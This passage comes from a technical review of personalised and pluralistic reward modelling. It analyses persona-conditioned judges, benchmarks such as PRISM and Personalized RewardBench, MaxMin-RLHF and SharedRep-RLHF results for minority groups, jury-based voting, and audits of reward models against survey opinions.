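That gain is much smaller than the one SynthesizeMe brought to a plain judge, but the baselines were different. A plain judge has not been trained on PRISM participants' preferences, so a user's past choices can provide information about tastes that all participants share as well as that user's own. A pooled model has already learned the shared tastes. Some of SynthesizeMe's gain could therefore be general adaptation to the dataset.

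One way to find out would be to give the judge another participant's history. The gain would depend on knowing this particular user if accuracy fell back to the plain judge's level, and would come from tastes that participants share if accuracy stayed the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) makes a similar comparison, scoring each user's held-out pairs with a reward fitted to that user, one fitted to a randomly chosen other user, and one fitted to everybody.

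The paper defines the gain from personalisation as the difference in score between the user's own reward and the other user's. This is a good test of whether the model has learned something individual, but it can overstate the practical benefit. Suppose the user's own reward scored 66%, the other user's 60% and the pooled reward 65%. The gain by the paper's definition would be six points, but a developer who replaced the pooled reward with the user's own would gain only one.

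### How many choices a persona needs

Ryan and colleagues varied how many past choices SynthesizeMe received, using Llama 3.3 70B. On Chatbot Arena, each extra choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, and five choices were enough to beat the plain judge. Accuracy did not rise in the same way on PRISM. The researchers suggest this is because PRISM users had only five or six conversations, so extra choices often came from further turns on the same topic.

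*TasteRoute* (2026) found a similar threshold in video generation. A personal router, which picks the video generator that best suits an individual, did worse than a router trained on everyone's choices until it had about ten labelled groups of videos from that person. The personal router was still improving at the largest amount of data tested.

These findings suggest that the PRISM comparison is a hard test for personas, because each user provides little data and much of it is repetitive. They don't show how much accuracy would improve with hundreds of conversations per user. Ryan and colleagues note that academic researchers have no dataset of that size from returning users, although companies that run chatbots could collect one.

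### Past choices against demographics

Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's history is more valuable than demographic facts. Their results support this for the largest model, but the picture is less clear for smaller ones:

| PRISM accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge given demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Judge given a persona and past choices | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
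| Judge given past choices only | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

With the 3B model, demographics beat SynthesizeMe by almost three points. With the 8B model, SynthesizeMe was ahead by 1.2 points, within the margin of error. With the 70B model, past choices had a clear advantage and demographics did not help. Larger models may be better at working out what a set of choices has in common, while a small model can more easily use a fact such as a person's religion.

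The judges' instructions also differed, which may explain some of the gap. The demographic judge had to give a confidence rating as well as a prediction, while SynthesizeMe's judge had to reason about the user's tastes. VPL, at 58.2%, also beat the demographic judge, but VPL is a trained reward model, so that comparison is weak evidence of how useful each kind of information is. A fairer test would train one model on the same pairs twice, once with demographic facts and once with past choices.

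In the bottom row of the table, the 70B judge did as well with past choices alone as with past choices and a persona. With a persona but no past choices, it scored 53.8%, slightly below the plain judge. At 8B, a persona written with the optimized instructions helped without past choices, scoring 55.0%. But on this evidence, a written persona adds little once a strong model can read the person's past choices.

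The personas may have been too general. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. For the 70B model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user's statement, but about 47% matched the statement of a user chosen at random. Among the Chatbot Arena personas, 93 fell into a cluster called "Analytical Depth", 82 into "Structured Information" and eight into the cluster for humour. Many people would say they value clear, well-organised analysis, so describing a user this way does little to predict how they will differ from others.

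A written persona still has practical advantages that its accuracy doesn't reflect. A user can correct it, a developer can pass it to a different model, and it is much shorter than a list of conversations. These advantages matter only if the description is true, and the matching test suggests that many descriptions fit almost anyone.

### Inferring the person and judging for them

A persona-conditioned reward model can fail because its assumptions about the user are wrong, or because it picks the wrong answer even when those assumptions are right. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), divide a reward model's error into these two parts. They use "context" for whatever settles an otherwise ambiguous choice, such as a persona, a criterion or a description of the situation.

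For a simplified version, let q be the chance that the inferred persona is right. Then

accuracy = q × (accuracy with the right persona) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with a wrong one).

Suppose a model judges correctly 50% of the time when it infers the wrong persona. If it infers the right persona 20% of the time and then judges correctly 75% of the time, its overall accuracy is 55%. A second model that infers the right persona half the time and then judges correctly 60% of the time also scores 55%. Better information about users, such as more of their choices or answers to more revealing questions, could raise the first model's accuracy to as much as 75%. It would help the second model little, because that model would score only 60% even if it always inferred the right persona.

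To test judgement separately, Pitis and colleagues built pairs of answers and gave each pair two contexts that favour opposite answers, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%. Existing models did better when they received the context but did not make full use of it. The researchers then trained a reward model on such data, and it judged answers in context more accurately than GPT-4 on their tests. Models can therefore learn judgement separately from learning about any particular user.

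In one experiment with SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues had one language model write the personalised prompt and another use it to judge. The size of the judging model mattered most, and GPT-4o-mini benefited even from prompts written by the 3B Llama model. If inferring the persona had been the main obstacle, changing the writer should have mattered more. But the prompts also contain the user's actual choices, from which a strong judge can draw its own conclusions, so a poor persona may do limited damage.

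*PersonaFeedback* (2025) gives models an explicit persona, so they do not have to infer one, and asks which of two answers to a question suits that person better. Human annotators labelled roughly 8,300 cases, which the researchers sorted into three levels of difficulty. Even the strongest models fell short at the hardest level, although people also found those cases difficult. The annotators were judging on behalf of a person they knew only from a description, so their labels may reflect stereotypes that the description suggests.

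*P-GenRM* tries to improve both parts by inferring a changing persona together with the criteria for judging answers. It can also score answers against several sets of criteria for each user, combine the scores, and use the preferences of similar users. It reports an average improvement of a little over 2% over earlier methods, and about 3% more from the repeated scoring. Averaging several attempts reduces random errors in both parts, so we can't tell from the improvement which part was the greater problem.

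### A benchmark that reverses the order

Ma and colleagues tested the same trained methods on Personalized RewardBench, which pairs two answers to each question, one that meets the user's personal criteria and one written to avoid them. The criteria come from LaMP-QA, an existing dataset of personal questions. The comparison below averages their results across the three subject areas, weighted by the number of questions in each.

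| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | PersonalRewardBench (PRISM) | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate reward model | 64.3% | 59.3% |
| SynthesizeMe reward model | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| GPO | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 50.0% |

VPL beat the aggregate model by more than five points here, after losing to it by six on PRISM. The answers in this test differ mainly in how well they cover what the user asked for. Human raters gave the preferred answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the personal criteria, and the others between 1.4 and 1.5. Real answers from two chatbots rarely differ so sharply on anything personal. This test therefore favors a method that can pick up individual needs over one that has learned general quality.

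Other results from the same test make it hard to attribute VPL's lead to knowledge of the user. The test has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several choices by the same person. InternLM2-7B, a standard reward model that received no information about the user, scored between 66% and 75% in the three areas, higher than VPL in each. The choice of base model and its earlier training seem to have mattered at least as much as personalisation.

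The users also didn't choose between these answers, because the criteria alone determined the winner. A user might prefer an answer that misses some of their stated concerns if it is shorter or raises something they hadn't thought of. PRISM records choices that users actually made, which are hard to predict partly because moods and mistakes affect them.

The benchmarks therefore disagree partly because they define a correct answer differently:

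| Test | What the model may know about the user | What decides the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench | Past choices, or demographics on PRISM | The user's own choice or rating |
| *PersonaFeedback* | A written persona | Annotators who judge for that persona |
| Personalized RewardBench | Past questions, or nothing | Personal criteria attached to the question |

PRISM and Personalized RewardBench measure different skills, so a score of 60% on the first can't be compared directly with 75% on the second. The highest achievable score on PRISM is also unknown, because the dataset doesn't show how consistent each person's choices are.

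### The predicted value of knowing the user

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how much better off people would be if a system acted on a model's predictions. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimates something closer to this. It estimates users' preferences and uses those estimates to compare routers, which are systems that choose which language model's answer to show. The baseline router always shows answers from the model with the highest average utility.

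A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, and one also given the user's preferences reached 65%. An even match would be 50%, so adding the user's preferences accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained. The personalised router also chose models with lower average benchmark scores, which suggests that a model with a mediocre average can still be the best choice for some people.

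These wins are predicted from estimated preferences, since users did not vote between the router's selections and the baseline's. This method can overstate the router's performance. If the estimates wrongly indicate that a user loves humour, the router will pick a humorous answer and the evaluation will count it as a success. If users' true preferences were only half as far from indifference as the estimates imply, a predicted win rate of 65% would correspond to a real one of 57.5%. The error could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require new choices by the same users.

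The router picked among answers that several models had already written. The gain was smaller when it chose a model before any had answered, because it then had to predict what each would write. A company that wanted the full gain would have to pay to generate several answers and show only one.

Zervas also found that adding the user's preferences to the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as personalised routing, and that combining the two worked better. If this holds with real choices, a system may get much of the benefit of a persona without training a conditioned reward model. It would still have to find out what the user prefers, which was the hard part on PRISM.

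The 65% figure doesn't contradict Chen and Zheng's 0.13 points, which measure how much personal information improved predictions of which answer people had already chosen. Zervas's router instead picks, from several models' answers, the one that best fits the user's estimated preferences. Suppose a user slightly prefers formal answers. Two answers in a random pair will usually be about equally formal, so knowing this preference rarely changes the prediction. A router can pick the most formal answer available, so the preference affects what the user gets much more often. Small gains in pairwise accuracy could therefore be compatible with larger gains from selection, provided the estimated preference is real.

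### Whether people prefer the personalised answers

None of these tests shows that a more accurate persona-conditioned reward model leads to answers that people like better. Ma and colleagues come closest by testing best-of-16 selection and policy training, but they judged success by the same kind of personal criteria that define their benchmark. To test this directly, researchers could have a conditioned model and an aggregate one select from the same answers, then ask users to choose blind between the results.

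Studies of personalised answers more generally give reason for caution. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected 550 conversations from real users and had people judge each stage of a language model's personalisation: extracting facts about the user from earlier conversations, choosing those relevant to a new request, and writing an answer that used them.

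*Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), Language Interaction Lab's account of the study, reports problems at every stage. The facts that models extracted were unreliable, and models considered two to three times as many of them relevant as people did. LLM judges rated the personalised answers highly, but people judged them no better than generic ones.

That last result matters for any experiment that measures success with an LLM judge. If a user mentions once that they have a dog, a judge with that fact in its prompt will rate an answer about holiday plans as well personalised if it keeps mentioning the dog. The user may find the same answer irrelevant or irritating. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to favour answers that visibly refer to the user over answers that are usefully adapted to them.

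In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, the verdict depended on whether the evaluator saw the user's profile. The test compares answers written with the profile to answers written without it. The answers written without the profile won 62.5% of comparisons when the evaluator could not see it, and 54.8% when the evaluator saw it.

Results varied widely by type of user. Expressive users preferred the answers written with a profile 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, while users who rarely responded did so only 38% to 40% of the time. The benefit of a profile also shrank as the conversation itself revealed more about what the user wanted. A profile is most useful when the right answer depends on the person and the conversation hasn't yet revealed much about them. A system could therefore do better by using the profile only when it is likely to matter.

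A preferred answer may have effects that a preference pair doesn't record. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model with no personalisation, some used one that could draw on their earlier conversations, and others used one that had their answers to an initial survey. People who used the personalised models came to differ in how they sought advice and shared information. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't account for such changes.

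## Experiments that measure how minority groups fare

An average over all users can hide how a small group fares, because a model can serve that group badly and lose only a few points overall. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured results for majority and minority groups separately and proposed training the policy for whichever group is worst off.

### A limit on what one reward can represent

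Chakraborty and colleagues divide people into groups, each with its own probability of choosing one answer over another. If η(u) is group u's share of the population, the pooled choices follow

p(A over B) = sum over groups u of η(u) × p_u(A over B),

and an aggregate reward model with unlimited data learns this mixture. Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority that chooses A 90% of the time, and 20% to a minority that chooses A 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 74%, which is 16 points off for the majority and 64 points off for the minority. With two groups, each group's error is the other group's share multiplied by the distance between them, so the smaller group always has the larger error.

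The paper's impossibility theorem extends this to the policy. A group's alignment gap is the reward it loses because developers trained the policy on the aggregate reward instead of the group's own. The theorem gives

gap(u) ≥ (c / β²) × sum over groups k of η(k) × distance(u, k),

where c depends on how the model represents answers and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A weaker penalty allows a larger gap, because the policy can move further towards a reward that isn't the group's own.

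"Impossibility" here means only that one reward cannot exactly fit groups that differ; the loss may be small in practice. The formula's bound also seems too strong for three or more groups. If three equal groups choose A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the pooled probability is 50%, which is exactly right for the middle group. The bound is still positive for that group because it adds up the distances to the other two groups, which lie in opposite directions, whereas the group's loss depends on its distance from the average.

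### Sorting people into groups and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF first fits a reward model to each group. This requires the number of groups and a record of which choices came from the same person, but not each person's group membership. Each round assigns every user to the reward model that gives their choices the highest joint probability, then refits each model on its assigned users. If one model gives each of a user's five choices a probability of 70% and another gives each 40%, the products are 0.168 and 0.010, so the user joins the first model's group.

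This sorting could go wrong when people choose inconsistently. Suppose two groups have opposite tastes, but members follow their group's taste in only 60% of their choices. Even with correct reward models, five choices would put a user in the right group just 68% of the time. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of users, 65% of the people sorted into the smaller group would belong to the larger one, so the reward learned for the smaller group would mostly reflect the majority's tastes.

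The policy then trains on the objective

maximize: (the lowest average reward of any group) − β × D(policy, starting policy),

where D measures how far the policy has moved. At each step the algorithm works out every group's average reward, finds the lowest, and adjusts the policy to raise it. If another group falls to the bottom, training switches to that one.

Suppose a school can send only one version of a letter to all parents. Eighty percent of the parents read the language fluently, and the other 20% are still learning it.

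| Letter | Reward for fluent readers | Reward for learners | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Mostly pictures | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Plain language | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Leaving the penalty aside, a policy that maximizes the average writes the detailed letter, and a max-min policy writes the plain one. The plain letter scores five points higher for learners and four points lower for fluent readers. The max-min choice would be the same if learners were 1% of parents, because it doesn't depend on group size.

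The max-min policy's choice of letter depends on where each group's zero point lies, which cannot be inferred from people's choices. If all the learners' rewards were ten points higher, fluent readers would be the group with the lowest reward, and the policy would write the detailed letter.

### Results as the minority shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2, a small language model, which wrote continuations of film reviews. One group, which supplied 80% of the training pairs, preferred the more positive text, and the other group preferred the shorter text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. Such reviews satisfy both groups, so this test didn't require a trade-off between their preferences.

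A larger experiment used GPT-4 to play annotators with opposing tastes, and trained Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters. The researchers changed the ratio of the two groups and measured how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices. They also measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's. These are the results for one pair of tastes:

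| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Policy win rate, majority | Policy win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | not reported | not reported | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Accuracy for the minority group was 28 points lower at 10:1 than at 1:1. But overall accuracy, weighted by each group's share of users, was 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would have seen no loss.

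Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's preferences came as soon as one group outnumbered the other. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and a two-to-one majority is enough to make its preferred answer score higher on most contested pairs. A larger majority widens the gap between the scores but rarely changes which answer scores higher.

The paper's headline claim is that MaxMin-RLHF improves the minority's win rate by over 33%. This matches the rise from 45.1% to 60.0% in the table, a gain of 15 points, or a third in relative terms. The researchers report only one MaxMin result for each pair of tastes, and they describe the grouping step with equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 row is probably the fairest comparison. The same group gained eight points over that row, and the corresponding gains for the other two pairs of tastes were two and three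 points.

Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven points and no single gain is reliable. The trend is better evidence, because for both of the other pairs of tastes, the minority's win rate under ordinary RLHF fell at every step as its share shrank, from 54.0% to 46.0% for one pair and from 52.6% to 45.0% for the other.

The grouping step put every user in the right group after four rounds. But the simulated annotators followed fixed instructions, and the researchers knew there were two groups.

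### When a small group supplies too little data

Max-min training relies on an accurate reward for the worst-off group, but a small group provides few choices from which to learn one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and the method brought the two groups close to parity only when that share reached about 20%.

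The likely error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, so the error bound for its reward is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Max-min training may then strongly optimize a score that only loosely reflects what the minority wants.

Mukherjee and colleagues learn features from everyone's choices and only a few weights from each group's own choices, as LoRe does for individuals. If the underlying language model represents each answer with 1,000 numbers, a separate linear reward for the minority has 1,000 values to fit from the minority's choices. With two shared features and weights that sum to one, only one value has to be fitted from those choices.

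Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Their guarantee seems too strong, because it doesn't depend on how much data the group itself supplied. It would imply an accurate reward even for a group that had made no choices, though the data would contain no information about that group's weights. Shared features reduce the amount of data a small group must supply, but the group must always supply some.

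They also calculate how much extra data is needed to identify which group is worst off. The amount grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so a gap half as large requires about 16 times as much data. This may matter less than it sounds, since confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off should do little harm.

They compared the methods on three tasks, using formulas to simulate the groups:

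- For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity. The minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%.
- For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation in the form of questions.
- For chatbot dialogue, the minority cared only about helpfulness. The majority gave helpfulness 30% and harmlessness 70%.

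| Task and minority share | Minority score, MaxMin | Minority score, SharedRep | Majority score, MaxMin | Majority score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
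| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |
| Dialogue, 10% | −0.057 | −0.030 | −0.221 | −0.244 |

SharedRep-RLHF helped both groups on film reviews at every minority share tested. On mathematics, it more than doubled the minority's score at a 5% share, but the minority scored higher under MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. At those shares, the minority may have supplied enough choices for its own reward to be learned separately, so limiting that reward to shared features may have lost detail. Mukherjee and colleagues say MaxMin-RLHF's higher minority scores came at the majority's expense. That is true at 20% but not at 15%, where the majority scored about the same under both methods.

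MaxMin-RLHF also did worse for the mathematics minority at 5% than at 1%, despite having five times as much data from that group. Results probably vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of about 0.003, so the large gain at 5% is less certain.

The dialogue results are the weakest. The minority gained 0.055 at a 1% share and 0.027 at 10%, with a margin of error of 0.024 on each score. The majority scored lower than the minority in this task, and at the 1% share SharedRep-RLHF lowered the majority's score from −0.119 to −0.329. SharedRep-RLHF therefore did worse on the score of the worst-off group, which max-min training is meant to raise.

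In the version published at AAAI-26, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that choices do not determine the zero point of each group's reward. They argue that assuming a linear reward makes comparisons between groups well defined. This gives the algorithm a definite answer, but the zero point then depends on how a language model represents text, so a score of zero need not mean the same level of satisfaction for both groups.

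### Which personalised models protect a dissenting user

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF both produce one policy for everyone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models that score answers differently for each user. It compares eight methods on three datasets that differ greatly in how much their users disagree. The methods include a model trained on majority votes, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, GPO, and Li and colleagues' model with a learned vector per user.

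| Dataset | Who makes the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% dissent | How often each user matches the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposing tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | Five paid annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalisation helped most where users disagreed most. The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% when disagreement was strong, but nearly all the methods performed alike on the Reddit summaries. Li and colleagues' model had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6% better than separate models. An LLM judge given the user's three most relevant past choices was little more accurate than guessing, perhaps because the judge was a small model.

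Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if their choices match the majority vote less than half the time. This definition is strict for a small panel, because each user's own vote can help decide the majority. If five people voted by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time on average. Only one user in the three datasets meets the definition. This is the eighth user in PersonalLLM, who matches the majority 33% of the time, so a model that predicted the majority vote perfectly would be wrong about this user on about two-thirds of pairs.

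The model trained on majority votes failed this user, and a separate reward model served the user well. Li and colleagues' model succeeded only partly, despite its higher average. Its training loss may explain why:

loss = −α × log P(choice | user) − (1 − α) × log P(choice | generic user).

The second term trains the model to predict choices without information about who made them. This helps users who resemble the majority, especially when they have supplied little data, but it probably makes the shared parts of the model fit less well for users who usually disagree with the majority.

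Separate reward models are hard to use in practice because each one needs a lot of data. PersonalLLM has 333,000 samples for eight users, far more per person than PRISM has. GPO came close to the accuracy of a fully trained separate model with only 30 to 300 pairs from a new user. Although GPO and VPL adapted quickly to new users, Dong and colleagues do not credit either with protecting minority users, whom other methods served better.

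Fine-tuning a reward model on individual users' choices can also make it much worse at judging safety and reasoning, which Dong and colleagues call a personalisation tax. They fine-tuned a model already trained for safety and reasoning, then tested it again on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Its performance barely changed after training on the Reddit summaries, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% after training on PersonalLLM or P-SOUPS.

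Personalisation may cause less of the loss than that name suggests. Further training on a narrow dataset can weaken a model's other abilities, no matter whose choices the dataset records. Fine-tuning the same model on the same amount of pooled data would show how much of the loss comes from fitting individuals. RewardBench tests only the reward model, so it is also unclear how much of the loss would carry over to a policy trained on these rewards.

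### A jury of personalised reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personalised reward models to choose one answer for everyone. Like LoRe, the method first learns shared features and a set of weights for each person, but it allows negative weights, so one person can dislike a feature that others value. A language model then writes several candidate answers, the reward model of each person on a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

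Ballots record only the order of the answers, so multiplying all of a juror's rewards by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ballot. Voting therefore avoids comparing one juror's rewards with another's, but it also ignores how strongly each juror prefers one answer to another.

As people's values change, the developer can collect a few new choices, fit weights for new jurors and retire old ones, while the shared features stay fixed. Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury can drift from the population. The limit has three parts, which come from errors in the jurors' weights, the finite number of jurors, and jurors going out of date. If values shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury keeps its last ω rounds, the part from outdated jurors is at most (ω − 1) × δ / 2. Keeping more rounds gives a small group more chances of a seat but also keeps older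 opinions on the jury.

The proof of concept used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set each group's average values by hand along six moral dimensions, such as care, equality and respect for authority, and individuals varied around those averages. The 16th-century population was 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, the 20th-century population was 50% traditionalists and 50% liberals, and the 21st-century population was 70% progressives and 30% conservatives. Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

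With weights estimated from 20 choices per person, the reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs as the simulated person would have. The six dimensions were given in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could discover them from choices.

Freedman compared four voting rules: Borda count, Copeland, plurality, and instant runoff. Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to those jurors' next preferences. Its advantage is that near-copies of an answer don't split that answer's support, which matters because language models often write several similar candidates.

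All four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases when the jury came from a single century, but on only one of the three questions when jurors were drawn equally from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century one. The 16th-century jurors ranked answers much more alike than the others did, and a united third of a jury can win when a rule emphasises first choices and the other jurors split their support.

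The result also depended on which 30 people served. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 random draws of the mixed jury. Small groups may also have no juror at all. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a 21% chance of being left off a random jury of 30.

Freedman reports which answers won, but not how well they suited the reformists, conservatives or other minorities within each century. Although the experiment shows that the choice of jurors and voting rule can change the outcome, it doesn't establish that juries treat minorities better than an aggregate reward does. Freedman also cautions that the experiment is too small to support general conclusions about voting rules.

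### How realistic the minorities are

Most of the minorities in these experiments are artificial. Chakraborty and colleagues created theirs with a sentiment classifier, text length and instructions to GPT-4, while Mukherjee and colleagues used scoring formulas. Freedman chose each group's average moral weights by hand. In Dong and colleagues' study, the dissenting user was a reward model, and the only human participants were five Reddit annotators, none of whom counted as a minority user.

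Artificial groups let researchers change a minority's share while keeping its preferences fixed, and this is how they found that a two-to-one majority is enough to cause most of the harm to the minority. But in the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues, every member of a group has the same clear tastes, and Freedman's simulated people vary only around their group's average. Members of a real minority may disagree in less regular ways, belong to several groups or change their minds, which would make their preferences harder to learn from a few choices. The coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues is closer to real conditions because it uses real people's ratings and overlapping groups.

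### Sharing one answer

In the school example, a persona is the best remedy if the school can send different letters. Fluent readers get the detailed one, worth ten points to them, and learners get the one with pictures, worth nine. Both groups do better than with the plain letter. A separate reward for each group works equally well if the school knows, or can infer, each parent's group.

Neither remedy is enough if everyone must receive the same letter. Both can predict that the detailed letter suits only one of the groups, but the school still needs a rule for choosing which letter to send.

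| Remedy | Letter when everyone must share | Main risk for a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Persona input | None until the school adds a rule | Shared training may pull the group's scores towards the majority |
| Reward for each group | None until the school adds a rule | Too few choices to learn an accurate reward |
| Max-min objective | Plain language | An inaccurate reward or an arbitrary zero point |
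| Jury with seats in proportion | Detailed | Other jurors can outvote the group, or it may have no juror |

The max-min objective is the only remedy here designed to protect the worst-off group. It needs a separate reward for each group, which a persona-conditioned model can supply, so the remedies are partly complementary.

The jury picks the detailed letter under all four of Freedman's voting rules, because 80% of jurors rank it first. Reserving half the seats for learners would not make the plain letter win. Half the jurors would rank the letters detailed, plain, pictures, and the other half would rank them in reverse. Every pair would split 50–50, so all three letters would tie under Borda count and Copeland. The plain letter would lose under plurality and instant runoff because no juror would rank it first. It is worth six points to everyone, but the jurors' ballots record only that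 it is their second choice.

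## Audits of trained reward models: whose opinions they score highly

The experiments on minority groups mostly used simulated people and reward models that the researchers had trained themselves. An audit instead examines a trained reward model that someone else has released, often with little information about its annotators. The auditor uses the model to score answers on which real groups of people disagree, then checks which groups' answers score highest.

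### From scores to a distribution of opinions

Elle built an audit largely from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The reward model receives the question, the list of possible answers, and one of those answers as the reply to be scored. After repeating this for every answer, the auditor converts the scores into shares:

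share(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / sum over all answers c of exp(r(c)).

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores and survey results below are invented.

| Answer | Score | Model's share | Workers under 30 | Workers over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely happen | 0 | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Probably happen | 1.39 | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Probably not happen | 1.10 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
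| Definitely not happen | 0.69 | 20% | 10% | 40% |

These answers have a natural order, so Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by the number of steps they would move. To match the younger workers, 10% of the model's distribution has to move three steps, from one end of the scale to the other, which gives a distance of 0.3. The distance to the older workers is 0.55. The largest possible distance with four answers is 3, so

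alignment = 1 − distance / 3,

which is 0.90 for the younger workers and 0.82 for the older ones. The audit averages this figure over all the questions. For answers without an order it uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the shares answer by answer.

A reward model with no preference among the answers can still reach an alignment of 0.90. If it scored all four answers equally, each would have a 25% share, and its alignment would be 0.90 with the younger workers and 0.78 with the older ones. This baseline is higher for groups whose answers are spread more widely. Comparing each result with it would show how much of the alignment comes from differences in the model's scores.

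### Seven reward models and sixty groups

Elle audited seven open reward models from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation of models. The survey data came from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 Pew questions with answers from 60 overlapping groups. Elle also used PRISM and a stereotype test called BBQ.

| Reward model | Alignment with all PRISM respondents | Tendency on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
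| Beaver | 0.732 | Favoured stereotyped answers, never chose "unknown" |
| LLM-Blender | 0.809 | Fairly accurate |
| Pythia 1B | 0.833 | Favoured "unknown" |
| DeBERTa | 0.853 | Favoured stereotyped answers |
| Ultra | 0.887 | Fairly accurate |
| Starling | 0.893 | Fairly accurate |
| Pythia 7B | 0.930 | Favoured "unknown" |

Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. But the PRISM figures are harder to interpret than the survey figures because each PRISM prompt has only one rater, so they can't be used to measure how opinions on a prompt differ between people.

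The models differed less in how they ordered the groups. On OpinionQA, the mean rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Elle reports that the models aligned best with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

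This result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that language models lean towards secular values and self-expression. Flat scores might explain part of it, since they would put groups with firm, one-sided views at the bottom for every model, and the audit doesn't rule this explanation out.

The consistency also varied by attribute. The correlation was 0.91 for income, 0.83 for political party and 0.80 for age, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. Citizenship has only two groups, so each pair of models ranks them in either the same order (a correlation of 1) or opposite orders (−1). Seven models form 21 pairs, and an average of 0.05 means that 11 pairs had the same order and 10 had opposite orders, which happens when five models rank one group higher and two rank the other higher. On PRISM the correlations were lower, ranging from 0.08 to 0.66 across attributes.

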